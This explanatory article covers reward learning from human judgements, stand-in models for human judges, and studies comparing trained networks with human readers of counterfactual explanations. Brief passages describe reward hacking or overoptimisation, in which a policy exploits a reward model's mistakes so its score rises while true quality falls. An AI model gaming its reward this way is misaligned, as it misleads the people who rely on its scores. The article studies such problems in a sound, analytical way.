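# Models that stand in for human judges in reward learning, trained on explanations and counterfactuals

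## Why reward learning needs human judgements and what a stand-in for the judge does

Reward learning is a set of machine learning methods for inferring what people want an AI system to do from their behaviour or judgements. These methods produce a reward function, which gives a number to a state, a sequence of actions or an answer, with higher numbers for what people want more. Researchers then train the system to get high numbers. They use this approach for goals that nobody can put in a formula. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, even though no one has written down what makes an answer helpful.

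Human judgements are slow to collect and cost money, so researchers also build stand-ins, which are models they consult instead of asking a person. A stand-in can learn from people's verdicts alone or also from explanations, such as a written reason for the verdict, or a changed version of the same behaviour with the resulting change in reward.

### States, actions and policies

The terms come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces them with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The actions are turning the heater on and off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The reward function gives +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the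 resulting sequence of states and actions, such as the temperatures and heater switches over one evening, and a partial trajectory is a piece of that sequence. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over a trajectory.

The same scheme applies to language models in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and the answer gets a single score.

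The thermostat's reward function can be written in one line. When nobody can write the reward function for a task, there are two common ways to learn one. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would account for demonstrations, which are trajectories from an expert. Preference learning uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories or of two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons work so well for language models mainly because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. A reward function learned in either way, usually a neural network, is called a reward model.

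### From choices to numbers

Comparisons contain no numbers, so something has to connect "she picked A" with a reward for A. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers A to B when their rewards are r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is about 0.73. The formula predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95.

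Training runs this calculation in reverse, inferring the unknown rewards from the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. If the person picked A in the example, the penalty is about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is about 1.31, and the network's numbers shift further. Thousands of such corrections produce a network whose rewards make most of the recorded choices likely.

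The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. This is harmless for many purposes, because adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the ranking of trajectories of equal length. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change it either.

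The condition about length matters because adding a constant to every step's reward can change which of two trajectories of different lengths has the higher total. A trajectory of three steps worth 1 each beats one of five steps worth 0.5 each, 3 to 2.5. If every step is worth 1 more, the longer trajectory wins, 7.5 to 6. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, in tasks that end on success or failure, two reward functions that differ only by a constant can have different best policies, even though they predict identical preferences between trajectory pieces of equal length.

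Doubling the rewards 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 keeps their order but raises the predicted probability of choosing the better option from 0.73 to 0.88. How often people choose the worse option therefore carries information about how much better the other one is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) concludes that, given unlimited data, a judge who errs exactly as the formula predicts reveals the sizes of the rewards, while a judge who never errs reveals only their order. As the paper points out, this result depends heavily on the errors matching the formula exactly, and real people's errors are unlikely to do so.

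### How a wrong rule can fit every choice

Suppose a cleaning robot's owner cares about a vase on the floor and compares ten pairs of the robot's runs. In every pair, one run is slow and keeps clear of the vase, while the other is fast and passes close to it. She always picks the slow one. Two reward functions that fit her choices are Rule V, which subtracts 1 for passing close to the vase, and Rule S, which subtracts 1 for speed.

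| Run | In the owner's comparisons? | Rule V | Rule S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, clear of the vase | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, close to the vase | yes | −1 | −1 |
| Fast, clear of the vase | no | 0 | −1 |
| Slow, close to the vase | no | −1 | 0 |

Both rules give her choice between the runs she saw the same probability, 0.73, and another thousand pairs of the same sort would not distinguish them. But they rank the other two runs in opposite orders. A robot trained on Rule S would move slowly around the house and might still knock the vase over.

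The owner can settle whether the problem was speed or closeness by saying "it nearly hit the vase". A single comparison between a fast run that stays clear of the vase and a slow run that passes close to it would also settle this, but someone has to think of including that pair.

Much the same happens with language models. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases in preference data. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model can fit the choices by rewarding length. Some dataset builders remove such misleading cues by hand. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a set of programming comparisons that pairs a working program with a copy containing a deliberate bug. The dataset's makers deleted comments that would reveal the bug, so that style would not indicate the right choice.

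Larger and better-chosen datasets would fix the robot's problem, but not every problem of this kind. Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can fit the same data even when the data are unlimited. Often this ambiguity is harmless because all the candidates lead to the same best policy, but sometimes they lead to different ones. For example, an infallible judge might reveal only that, of three outcomes, the third beats the second and the second beats the first. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 fit these judgements, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 10. If the policy must choose between the second outcome for certain and a coin toss between the first and third, the certain outcome is worth 1 under both reward functions. The toss is worth 0.75 under the first, which therefore favours the certain outcome, and 5 under the second, which favours the toss.

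Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. They add that most of the sources they examined, including demonstrations and comparisons, leave similar ambiguities. They did not examine explanations. The theorem gives a reason to try them, but experiments are needed to show whether explanations resolve the ambiguities that other sources leave.

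### What the judgements cost

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that one human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided a crowdwork bill of at least $60,000, reported in 2022, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it covered. The estimate includes only labour and roughly indicates what a buyer would pay to collect similar data again. Synthetic samples, in which language models both write the conversation and judge the answers, cost them between one and two cents each.

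The price of human judgements adds up at the volumes that training uses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained their baseline on 200,000 choices made by a reward model. At $1.30 each, the same number of human choices would have cost $260,000. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, which would cost $52 million at the same price. People checked a small part of them, and language models and a reward model handled the rest. Lambert, who describes buying such data from a vendor, puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

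Labels also become outdated. They are most useful when people judge the output of the model being trained, or of a closely related one. That model changes as it trains, so a team that wants current judgements has to keep buying new ones.

### What an explanation can look like

A counterfactual is a changed version of a trajectory or an answer, shown with the resulting change in reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives in a straight line and receives a reward of +4. In the counterfactual, the car starts from the same state but swerves towards the other lane and receives +2. A reader can guess that the reward function penalises swerving, closeness to the other lane, or both. Like a single comparison, one counterfactual narrows the possible explanations without settling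 which is right, but there are fewer differences to consider because both versions start from the same state.

Judges can also explain a judgement by marking what mattered to it, such as a step in a trajectory, a word in an answer, or a feature like distance from the vase. Lambert describes a common version for mathematical reasoning, in which each step of a solution gets +1 if correct, 0 if neutral and −1 if wrong. With only a single verdict on the whole solution, the reward model would have to infer which step was wrong.

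A rationale is a reason stated in words for preferring one answer to another. *RightDiff* notes that professional annotators wrote a free-form rationale for each pair of answers in HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. In a rationale, an annotator can mention things that no one thought to define as a feature. But rationales are harder to turn into a training signal, and the reason a person states may not be the actual reason for their preference.

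Any of these can explain a person's judgement to a machine or a reward function to a person. The robot's owner can mark the moment near the vase to explain her verdict to the machine. An engineer can also generate counterfactuals that show the owner what a finished reward function rewards.

### Testing whether a reader has understood

The usual test of an explanation meant for readers is simulatability, which is how well someone who has read explanations of a model can predict its outputs on new cases. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, adopted a similar definition for its explainable AI programme, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). For the cleaning robot, the reader would study explanations of the learned reward function and then predict the reward it gives to a fast run that keeps clear of the vase. If the function is Rule S, the right prediction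 is −1, whatever the reader thinks of Rule S.

A raw score on this test can mislead, because a predictor may guess well without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore runs the test in two phases. The predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed one. It then predicts again with an explanation added. If 60 of 100 predictions are right without explanations and 75 are right with them, the explanations get credit for the 15 additional correct predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses a two-phase test, with both people and language models as predictors.

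The reader of an explanation is often a model rather than a person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the one under study, to predict that model's outputs using explanations. The second model's score estimates how useful the explanations would be to people.

### Two jobs for a stand-in

A stand-in can therefore replace a person in two quite different jobs.

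A model can stand in for a person who gives feedback or for a person who reads explanations. The first kind takes a trajectory, or a pair of answers, and predicts the person's judgement, so it is accurate when it agrees with that person. The second kind takes explanations of an existing reward function and predicts the rewards that function gives to new cases. Wehner and colleagues' proxy-human model is of the second kind.

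Suppose the robot has mistakenly learned Rule S as its reward function. A perfect stand-in for the owner's feedback would choose the fast, clear run over the slow, close one, as she would. A perfect stand-in for a reader of the explanations would predict that the reward function ranks them the other way round, and both would be right. The reader's success shows that the explanations are informative, but not whether the reward function is good. Using the reader's predictions as preference labels would train the robot on Rule S again.

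As Wehner and colleagues acknowledge, a neural network can weigh dozens of features at once, while people can weigh only a few. A network may therefore learn a great deal from explanations that would baffle a person, and its high score is then little evidence of how well people would understand them.

An ordinary reward model already stands in for the person who gives feedback. Lambert describes it as a model that imitates human preferences. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. It then scored the policy's answers, in place of a person, as the policy trained on about 31,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues go further and use a reward model as a simulated rater that produces the preference labels themselves. A known risk is overoptimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's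 mistakes, so that its score rises while the true score falls. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a common problem in such training.

Models trained on plain choices already work tolerably well, so explanations have to improve on them. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, though the answers may differ in many ways. A reason, a mark or a counterfactual points to the difference that mattered, which should let a model learn from fewer judgements and make fewer mistakes on cases unlike those it trained on. But writing a reason takes longer than clicking on an answer. If ten explained choices teach a model as much as thirty plain ones, but each takes five times as long, plain choices are the better use of the judges' time. The fair comparison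 is between models whose training data took the same human effort to produce, tested on cases like the last two rows of the robot's table, where the competing rules give different results.

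## A neural network that reads counterfactual trajectories in place of a person

A reward function learned from demonstrations is usually a neural network, so the people who trained it cannot tell what it rewards by inspecting it. Wehner and colleagues wanted to explain these reward functions with counterfactuals. To find out which counterfactuals are worth showing, they needed readers who would study hundreds of examples and then take a test. They used neural networks, which they called proxy-human models, instead of people.

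The best of these networks predicted the rewards of unfamiliar trajectories moderately well, with a correlation of 0.60. This is decent evidence that the counterfactuals contain usable information about the reward function, but much weaker evidence that people would learn from them. It is no evidence that such a network could give feedback in a person's place.

### The burning building

The experiments take place in Emergency, a simple grid world that represents a burning building. The six-by-six grid contains a player, seven people to rescue, some obstacles and a fire extinguisher in the bottom right corner. At each step the player can walk in one of four directions, interact with a neighbouring cell or stand still. Interacting with a person rescues them, and standing on the extinguisher's cell fights the fire. Each run lasts 75 steps and starts with the player, the people and the obstacles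 in random places.

Wehner and colleagues wrote the true reward function themselves. It gives 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step on the extinguisher. A player on the extinguisher should therefore leave to rescue someone whenever the detour takes fewer than ten steps.

The researchers trained a policy on this reward function and recorded 1,000 of its runs as expert demonstrations. They then applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks against each other, a new reward function and a second policy. The new reward function learns to distinguish the expert's runs from the second policy's, while the second policy learns to produce runs that the new reward function classifies as the expert's. After training, the second policy played another 1,000 full runs, and the researchers made one explanation from each.

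The expert in this procedure is a program whose goals can be stated in one sentence. The experiment therefore requires few resources, but the learned reward function approximates the program's goals and contains no information about what any person wants from a rescue robot.

### What makes a counterfactual worth showing

A counterfactual trajectory explanation has the same form as the swerving car example, with each reward given as an average per step. Suppose the player stands next to someone in danger. In the original trajectory, the player rescues them and the average reward is 4. In the counterfactual, the player walks away and the average is 2. A reader might conclude that the function rewards rescues.

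Wehner and colleagues use averages so that a longer trajectory does not get a bigger number just for being longer. They change sequences of actions rather than single states because an edited state might be unreachable by any sequence of actions, and because a single state cannot show a plan that takes several steps.

They collected nine criteria for good counterfactuals from the literature on explainable AI. Three hold automatically here because every counterfactual consists of legal moves, and the other six need to be measured.

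| Criterion | What it is meant to favour | How the researchers measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | A clear difference in reward | Size of the difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Two similar trajectories | Distance between the closest matching steps (smaller is better) |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike the earlier ones | Differences in length, starting time and direction of the reward change |
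| State importance | A start where the choice of action matters | A formula based on the policy's action probabilities |
| Realisticness | Counterfactuals that a trained policy might produce | The counterfactual's average reward minus the original's |
| Sparsity | Little for the reader to compare | Combined length of the two trajectories (smaller is better) |

For Proximity, the distance between two steps is 1.5 for each cell between the player's positions, plus 0.5 if the actions differ, plus an amount for any change in where the people are. If the player is two cells away from its original position and takes a different action, with the same people still waiting, the distance is 3.5. The researchers chose these numbers by trying several and checking them against their own sense of which trajectories look alike, which is one of the few places where human judgement enters the study.

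State importance is meant to start explanations where the policy strongly favours some actions over others, but maximising its formula would select the states where the policy is most undecided. The researchers maximise what they call the negative entropy of the policy, which they write as −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. That is the formula for entropy itself, which is highest when the policy has no preference. With two actions at 50% each, the formula gives 0.69, and with one at 99% and the other at 1%, it gives 0.06.

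The same formula appears in the version that Wehner and colleagues published at a 2024 workshop on AI ethics. The error may be only in the write-up. But if the code uses the printed formula, the results on State importance describe the reverse of the intended criterion, and the search for explanations favoured the wrong starting states. The correlations between predictions and rewards would still be valid, but for explanations chosen differently from how the text describes.

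Realisticness raises a different difficulty because it measures the same difference in reward as Validity but keeps the sign. If the counterfactual's reward is 2 higher than the original's, it scores well on both criteria. If its reward is 2 lower, Validity is just as high but Realisticness is low. The researchers reason that a policy trained on the reward function would tend to produce high-reward trajectories, so a high reward suggests a realistic trajectory. They could have measured realism more directly, since they had the policy's probabilities for every action.

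### From six scores to one

The researchers rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and call the weighted sum of the criteria the quality value. The overlap between Validity and Realisticness carries over into this sum. Suppose the differences in reward range from −4 to 4. A counterfactual that earns 2 more than the original gets 0.5 for Validity and 0.75 for Realisticness, while one that earns 2 less gets 0.5 and 0.25. The paper's most informative set of weights has 0.982 for Validity and 0.303 for Realisticness, so the two criteria together add 0.72 to the quality value of the better counterfactual and 0.57 to that of the worse one. The two weights jointly determine how strongly the search favors large differences and how strongly it favors improvements, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two criteria.

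Other criteria conflict. Candidate pairs with high Validity tended to score lower on Proximity, Diversity and Sparsity, presumably because long and dissimilar trajectories allow the rewards to differ more. Because the right balance depends on the reader, Wehner and colleagues propose a calibration phase that tries many random sets of weights and keeps the set whose explanations a particular reader learns the most from.

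A network suits this procedure because researchers can train a fresh copy for every set of weights. A person cannot forget one set of explanations before studying the next. Calibrating for people would probably mean testing each set of weights on a different group and settling for weights that work on average.

### Two ways to generate the pairs

The more thorough generator adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action by playing out random continuations. Starting from a state in the original run, the algorithm tries an action and then continues with random ones, with a 35% chance of stopping after each step. It pairs the result with a piece of the original run of the same length, computes the pair's quality value, and credits that value to the actions that led there. After ten such rounds, it chooses the action with the best estimate and repeats the process from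 the next state, until stopping is the best choice. The algorithm does this for every possible starting state and keeps the best pair. To save time, it skips actions that the learned policy would almost never take.

The other generator, deviate and continue, searches less. It samples actions from the learned policy until one leads to a different state from the original run, and it makes three such deviations in a row. Then it follows the policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. Like the first generator, it tries every starting state and keeps the best pair. A third generator, used as a baseline, picks a random starting state and takes random actions.

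Each generator produced 1,000 pairs, each with a new random set of weights. Since the weights averaged 0.5, a pair with full marks on all six criteria would score 3 on average.

| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and continue | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.1 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 20.96 | 20.45 | 42.58 |

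The differences in quality are statistically clear but not large. Monte Carlo search scores 0.12 higher than deviate and continue, about a quarter of the standard deviation within either group. Most of this lead comes from Realisticness, while deviate and continue does slightly better on Validity and State importance. Monte Carlo search takes roughly four hours to generate 1,000 pairs, while the random generator takes 40 seconds.

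Both search methods tend to select short trajectories from early in the run. Rewards fluctuated more at that stage, probably because more people were still waiting for rescue, and this helps a pair score well on Validity. As a result, a typical explanation from Monte Carlo search covers fewer than three steps.

### How the network reads a pair

The proxy-human model receives 46 features of each partial trajectory instead of the grid itself. The researchers chose features that they think could matter to the reward function, such as the number of people rescued, the number of steps on the extinguisher, the average distance to the nearest person, and how often the player stood next to someone and failed to rescue them. Other features record where on the grid the player spent its time. The model is a four-layer network that takes the features of both trajectories together, so its input is 92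 numbers per pair.

The network learns two tasks, because people learn from a counterfactual by comparing the two cases and also learn something from each case separately. In the single task, it predicts the average reward of each trajectory. In the contrastive task, it predicts the difference between them. With p for a predicted reward and r for the one the learned reward function gives, the losses for a pair are:

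single loss = (p(original) − r(original))² + (p(counterfactual) − r(counterfactual))²

contrastive loss = ((p(original) − p(counterfactual)) − (r(original) − r(counterfactual)))²

The pair from before has rewards of 4 and 2. If the network predicts 5 and 3, each prediction is off by 1 and the single loss is 2, but the predicted difference is right, so the contrastive loss is 0. If the network predicts 3.5 and 2.5, each prediction is off by 0.5 and the single loss is 0.5, but the predicted difference is 1 when it should be 2, so the contrastive loss is 1.

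Which pair of predictions is better depends on the weight of each task. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, Wehner's 2023 thesis with a fuller account of the experiments, gives the contrastive loss three times the weight of the single loss when training the layers that both tasks share. The predictions 5 and 3 then have a total loss of 2, while 3.5 and 2.5 have a total loss of 3.5. This weighting penalizes getting the gap between the two rewards wrong more than getting both rewards wrong by the same amount.

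In the thesis, a separate output layer predicts the difference in reward, while the paper's formula subtracts one predicted reward from the other. The separate layer's prediction may not match the subtraction. For example, the network could predict rewards of 3.5 and 2.5 but a difference of 2.

The contrastive task adds no new information about the reward function, because anyone who knows both rewards can subtract one from the other. It can only change which errors training prioritises. Wehner varied the contrastive task's weight from one eighth to 40 times that of the single task and found no trend in the scores, so there is little sign that emphasising the comparison helped this network learn.

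### What the network learned

For the main test, Wehner and colleagues trained ten networks on 800 pairs from each generator. They scored the networks by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual rewards, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Adding a constant to all the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number changes neither the correlation nor the ranking of runs of equal length.

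Wehner reports that the networks reached correlations of at least 0.95 on new pairs from the generator they were trained on, and that this held for all three generators, including the random one. The researchers then combined the held-out pairs from all three generators into one test set of 600 pairs. Networks trained on pairs from Monte Carlo search reached correlations of 0.60 on the single task and 0.59 on the contrastive task. Those trained on pairs from deviate and continue reached 0.51 and 0.53, and those trained on random pairs reached only 0.31 and 0.15.

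Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation with the other. A correlation of 0.60 corresponds to 36%, and 0.95 to about 90%. Even the best networks therefore failed to explain most of the variation in the mixed test. For each network, 200 of the pairs in that test came from its own generator, so its performance on the other 400 was presumably worse than the overall figure.

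Wehner and colleagues offer several possible causes. There may have been too few training pairs, the 46 features may leave out relevant details, and the explanations may not cover enough situations. The learned reward function is also noisy and often gives different rewards to similar situations. Poor coverage looks like the main cause, because the network scored 0.95 with the same features, number of pairs and noisy function when the test pairs came from a familiar generator. The network learned how the reward function treats one kind of detour, and only part of that carried over to other kinds. The cleaning robot's owner had a similar problem when all her comparisons were between slow, careful runs and fast, careless ones.

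The make-up of the mixed test also complicates the ranking of the generators. Two thirds of the pairs came from the two search methods, which both favour short trajectories from early in the run and optimise the same six criteria. Training pairs from either search method therefore resembled two thirds of the test, compared with one third for random pairs. This may explain some of the gap between 0.60 and 0.31. Scoring each network on each generator's pairs separately would show how much.

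All three generators produce counterfactual pairs, so the experiment cannot show that counterfactuals teach a network more than ordinary examples would. The natural control is a network trained on the same number of labels, using 1,600 unrelated partial trajectories with their rewards. If it did equally well on the mixed test, the benefit would come from having labelled examples, not from pairing them. Wehner speculates that learning from contrasts also helps with single predictions, and that people may therefore learn more from pairs than from separate trajectories.

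### Which criteria mattered

To test the criteria, the researchers drew 30 random sets of weights and used Monte Carlo search to generate 1,000 pairs for each. For each set, they trained ten networks on 800 of the pairs and checked whether giving a criterion more weight was associated with better predictions. Using a proxy makes an experiment of this size practical, since the same experiment with people would need 300 readers, each working through 800 pairs.

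Validity had the strongest correlation with how much the networks learned. Realisticness, Proximity, Diversity and State importance had moderate correlations, and Sparsity had almost none or a slightly negative one. The moderate values are uncertain because there were only 30 sets of weights. In a sample that small, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation above 0.36 or below −0.36 about one time in twenty.

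Wehner and colleagues suggest that Validity helps because it widens the range of labels. A network can more easily learn what causes differences in reward when they range from 0 to 4 than when most are 0.1 or 0.2. Pairs with large differences also have the most influence on a Pearson correlation, and networks trained with a high weight on Validity are trained on more of these pairs. Either effect would appear in almost any regression, whether or not the data were explanations. People might well find a stark contrast easier to learn from too, but this result is little evidence that they do.

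Validity cannot be the full explanation either. Monte Carlo search scored slightly lower on it than deviate and continue did, but the networks learned more from the Monte Carlo pairs.

The same set of weights was the most informative for both search methods on the single task, but the paper's appendix shows that this does not hold on the contrastive task. The main text reports the result without this restriction. On the contrastive task, the best set for Monte Carlo search gives Proximity a weight of 0.98, while the best set for deviate and continue gives it 0.658. The main text's best set gives Sparsity a weight of 0.851 even though Sparsity hardly correlated with learning, and the researchers say this may be a fluke.

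State importance is even harder to interpret. Its weight had a moderate positive correlation with learning when Monte Carlo search made the pairs. But the appendix lists the least informative set of weights for four cases, and in three of them the weight on State importance is above 0.9. If the code uses the printed formula, those sets put great weight on starting where the policy was undecided. With so few sets, however, the pattern could be due to chance, and the sign used in the code cannot be determined from the results.

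As a check, Wehner and colleagues repeated the experiments with linear regression in place of the neural network. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it cannot learn, for example, that being near the extinguisher matters only once everyone is safe. Its correlations on the mixed test were only between 0.1 and 0.4, and the order of the generators changed. Deviate and continue came first, Monte Carlo search second and random last. The ranking of the criteria also changed. For pairs from Monte Carlo search, Realisticness mattered most on both tasks, and Validity mattered less than it had for the neural network.

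The researchers consider the results for the two readers similar overall, and the results are largely similar for pairs from deviate and continue. They also point out that the linear model's low scores make it weak evidence about the generators. Still, changing the reader changed which generator and which criterion ranked first. Anyone choosing explanations for people would want to know which reader people resemble more, if either.

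### What the score implies about people

The proxy-human model's labels come from the learned reward function, so training pushes the model to match those labels by any method that works. A model of a human reader would have to predict what people conclude from the explanations, including their mistakes. Wehner and colleagues did not collect data on what people conclude. They acknowledge that their experiments do not prove that the explanations are informative for people, and say they use the measure only to evaluate the generators.

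People would probably find the task harder, judging by some of the thesis's results. Wehner trained a linear model on limited numbers of features and measured its squared error on new pairs. The error was 0.217 with all 46 features, 0.237 with 30, and 0.469 with ten. Predicting this reward function well seems to require keeping track of dozens of quantities, which people cannot do. For the same reason, the finding on Sparsity should not carry over to people. A network can handle longer trajectories almost as easily as short ones, but a person has to compare them step by step.

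The number of examples is another obstacle. At half a minute per pair, 800 pairs would take almost seven hours. Wehner accepts that showing a user this many is not feasible and hopes that people would need far fewer, since they generalise from fewer examples than neural networks do. That is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. A learning curve of the network's performance after ten or 50 pairs would at least show how much information a small set contains.

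Some studies have tested people on related questions. Wehner describes experiments in which Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared several ways of explaining reward functions to human participants. Participants understood the reward functions best when they saw them directly, and more complex functions were harder to understand and took more mental effort. But those reward functions were linear, so each could be shown as a short list of weights. A deep network has no such list, which is the reason for trying counterfactuals. Other researchers have run user studies of counterfactual explanations for policies and found some gains in understanding, but predicting what an agent will do is a different task from predicting how a reward function will score that behavior.

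The thesis called a user study the necessary next step, and the 2024 paper still listed one as future work. Such a study would ideally test more than how well participants predict rewards. These explanations are meant to let people notice where a reward function departs from what they want, and a reader can predict rewards fairly well while missing the one case that matters. Emergency would suit this test because the researchers know the true reward function. They could train a reward function with a deliberate flaw, such as one that gives no reward for rescuing people near a wall, and count how many participants find it.

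### What a replacement for human feedback would need

Wehner envisions a loop in which people demonstrate what they want, the system learns a reward function from their demonstrations, and people use counterfactuals to see where the reward function is wrong and correct it with new demonstrations. The proxy-human model has no role in this loop. Researchers use it beforehand to help choose a generator, and people still supply every judgement about what the system should do.

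To supply those judgements itself, the model would need labels from people. People probably couldn't provide average rewards per step, because nobody can watch three moves on a grid and say they are worth 3.2 each, but they can say which of two trajectories they prefer. With preferences as labels, the single loss would have no target values, and the Bradley-Terry formula could replace the contrastive loss. If the model's prediction for the original were 2 higher than for the counterfactual, the formula would give an 88% chance that the person prefers the original. The result would be an ordinary reward model trained on counterfactual pairs. Whether those pairs save any human effort would depend on how it compares with a reward model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

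The network's design would also have to change, because it takes the features of both trajectories as a single input, even when it predicts their rewards separately, and so cannot score a trajectory on its own. The 46 features only make sense in Emergency, so another task would need a new list or a network that works from the raw states. Generating the counterfactuals requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated grid but often impossible with a physical robot. Wehner and colleagues add that it may be difficult to cover enough situations in a large environment.

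The proxy-human model's correlation fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 or less when some of the test pairs came from a different algorithm, although the grid, rules and reward function stayed the same. The coverage of the training data would matter even more once a policy was being trained against the model, because the policy would produce unfamiliar trajectories and so raise the risk of overoptimisation.

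## Whether trained readers of explanations agree with human readers

Wehner and colleagues left the comparison with people for future work. Other researchers have made similar comparisons, but for classifiers and language models rather than reward functions. In the most direct one, networks and people did best with the same explanations, but the networks scored far higher. Other studies give more reason to doubt that trained readers agree with human readers, because people often fail to use explanations that contain plenty of information.

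Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, cite an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involve people. In the 97 user studies they reviewed, explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their measured understanding. A good stand-in for human readers would have to distinguish explanations that improve understanding from those that only feel helpful.

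### Three tasks for networks and people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose training a network to do the task planned for a user study, to find out which explanations are worth showing to people. They call the method SimEvals and the trained network an agent. They compared four common kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one case and shows the weights.
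- SHAP divides the output for one case among its features.
- Anchors gives a rule, such as a range of ages and a level of education, under which the model almost always gives the same answer.
- A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, so the curves themselves serve as the explanation.

In forward simulation, the reader predicts a model's output for a given case. The model here used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

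In the counterfactual reasoning task, the reader predicts whether raising one feature would raise the output. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether making it longer would make it more expensive. In the artificial data, the price of some items rose with length up to a turning point and then fell, while the price of others fell and then rose. Each item had its own pricing model, so neither agents nor people could succeed by memorising one.

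In data debugging, the reader decides whether a model's training data contained a systematic error. Chen and colleagues created the error by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38. Such an error is hard to detect from a single case, so each question covered up to 1,000 cases, and participants saw the explanations as scatter plots.

To train an agent, the researchers turn everything a participant would see into numbers. For a piece of furniture with a LIME explanation, the input is the height, length and price, plus an importance score for each. As with the proxy-human model, the labels are the right answers rather than the answers people would give. The agent, a neural network, learns from up to 1,000 such questions and then answers 250 new ones. The researchers train a separate agent for each kind of explanation and another without explanations.

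Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people online for counterfactual reasoning and 80 for data debugging, with 20 in each condition. Each person answered 15 training questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. For forward simulation, Chen and colleagues used human results from an earlier study.

### Same winners, different scores

| Task | Explanation | Agents | People |
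| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data debugging | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For both agents and people, LIME clearly beat the other conditions in the counterfactual reasoning task, and SHAP and GAM did in the data debugging task. The differences between conditions were statistically significant for people. If the best conditions for people had been chosen at random, one of four in the first task and two of four in the second, the agents' results would have matched both choices one time in 24.

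However, Chen and colleagues had reasons to expect these winners. Earlier researchers had pointed out that a positive SHAP score does not mean that raising the feature raises the output, and some data scientists had already found the missing-age error using SHAP and GAM. The tasks mostly compare explanations that contain the answer with explanations that are barely relevant to it, so they are a much weaker test of whether agents can rank several informative explanations as people would.

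The scores themselves differ a lot between agents and people. In counterfactual reasoning, LIME improved the agents' accuracy by 39 points over no explanation and people's by 21. The agents' larger training sets don't explain the difference, because after 16 training questions the agent with LIME was right 94.5% of the time, while people averaged 69.4% after 15.

That human average probably combines two groups. The standard deviation among participants with LIME was about 28 points, and Chen and colleagues believe that many, but not all, of them learned to use the scores. If eight of the 20 had found a perfect rule and the other 12 had guessed, the average would have been 70% and the standard deviation about 26 points.

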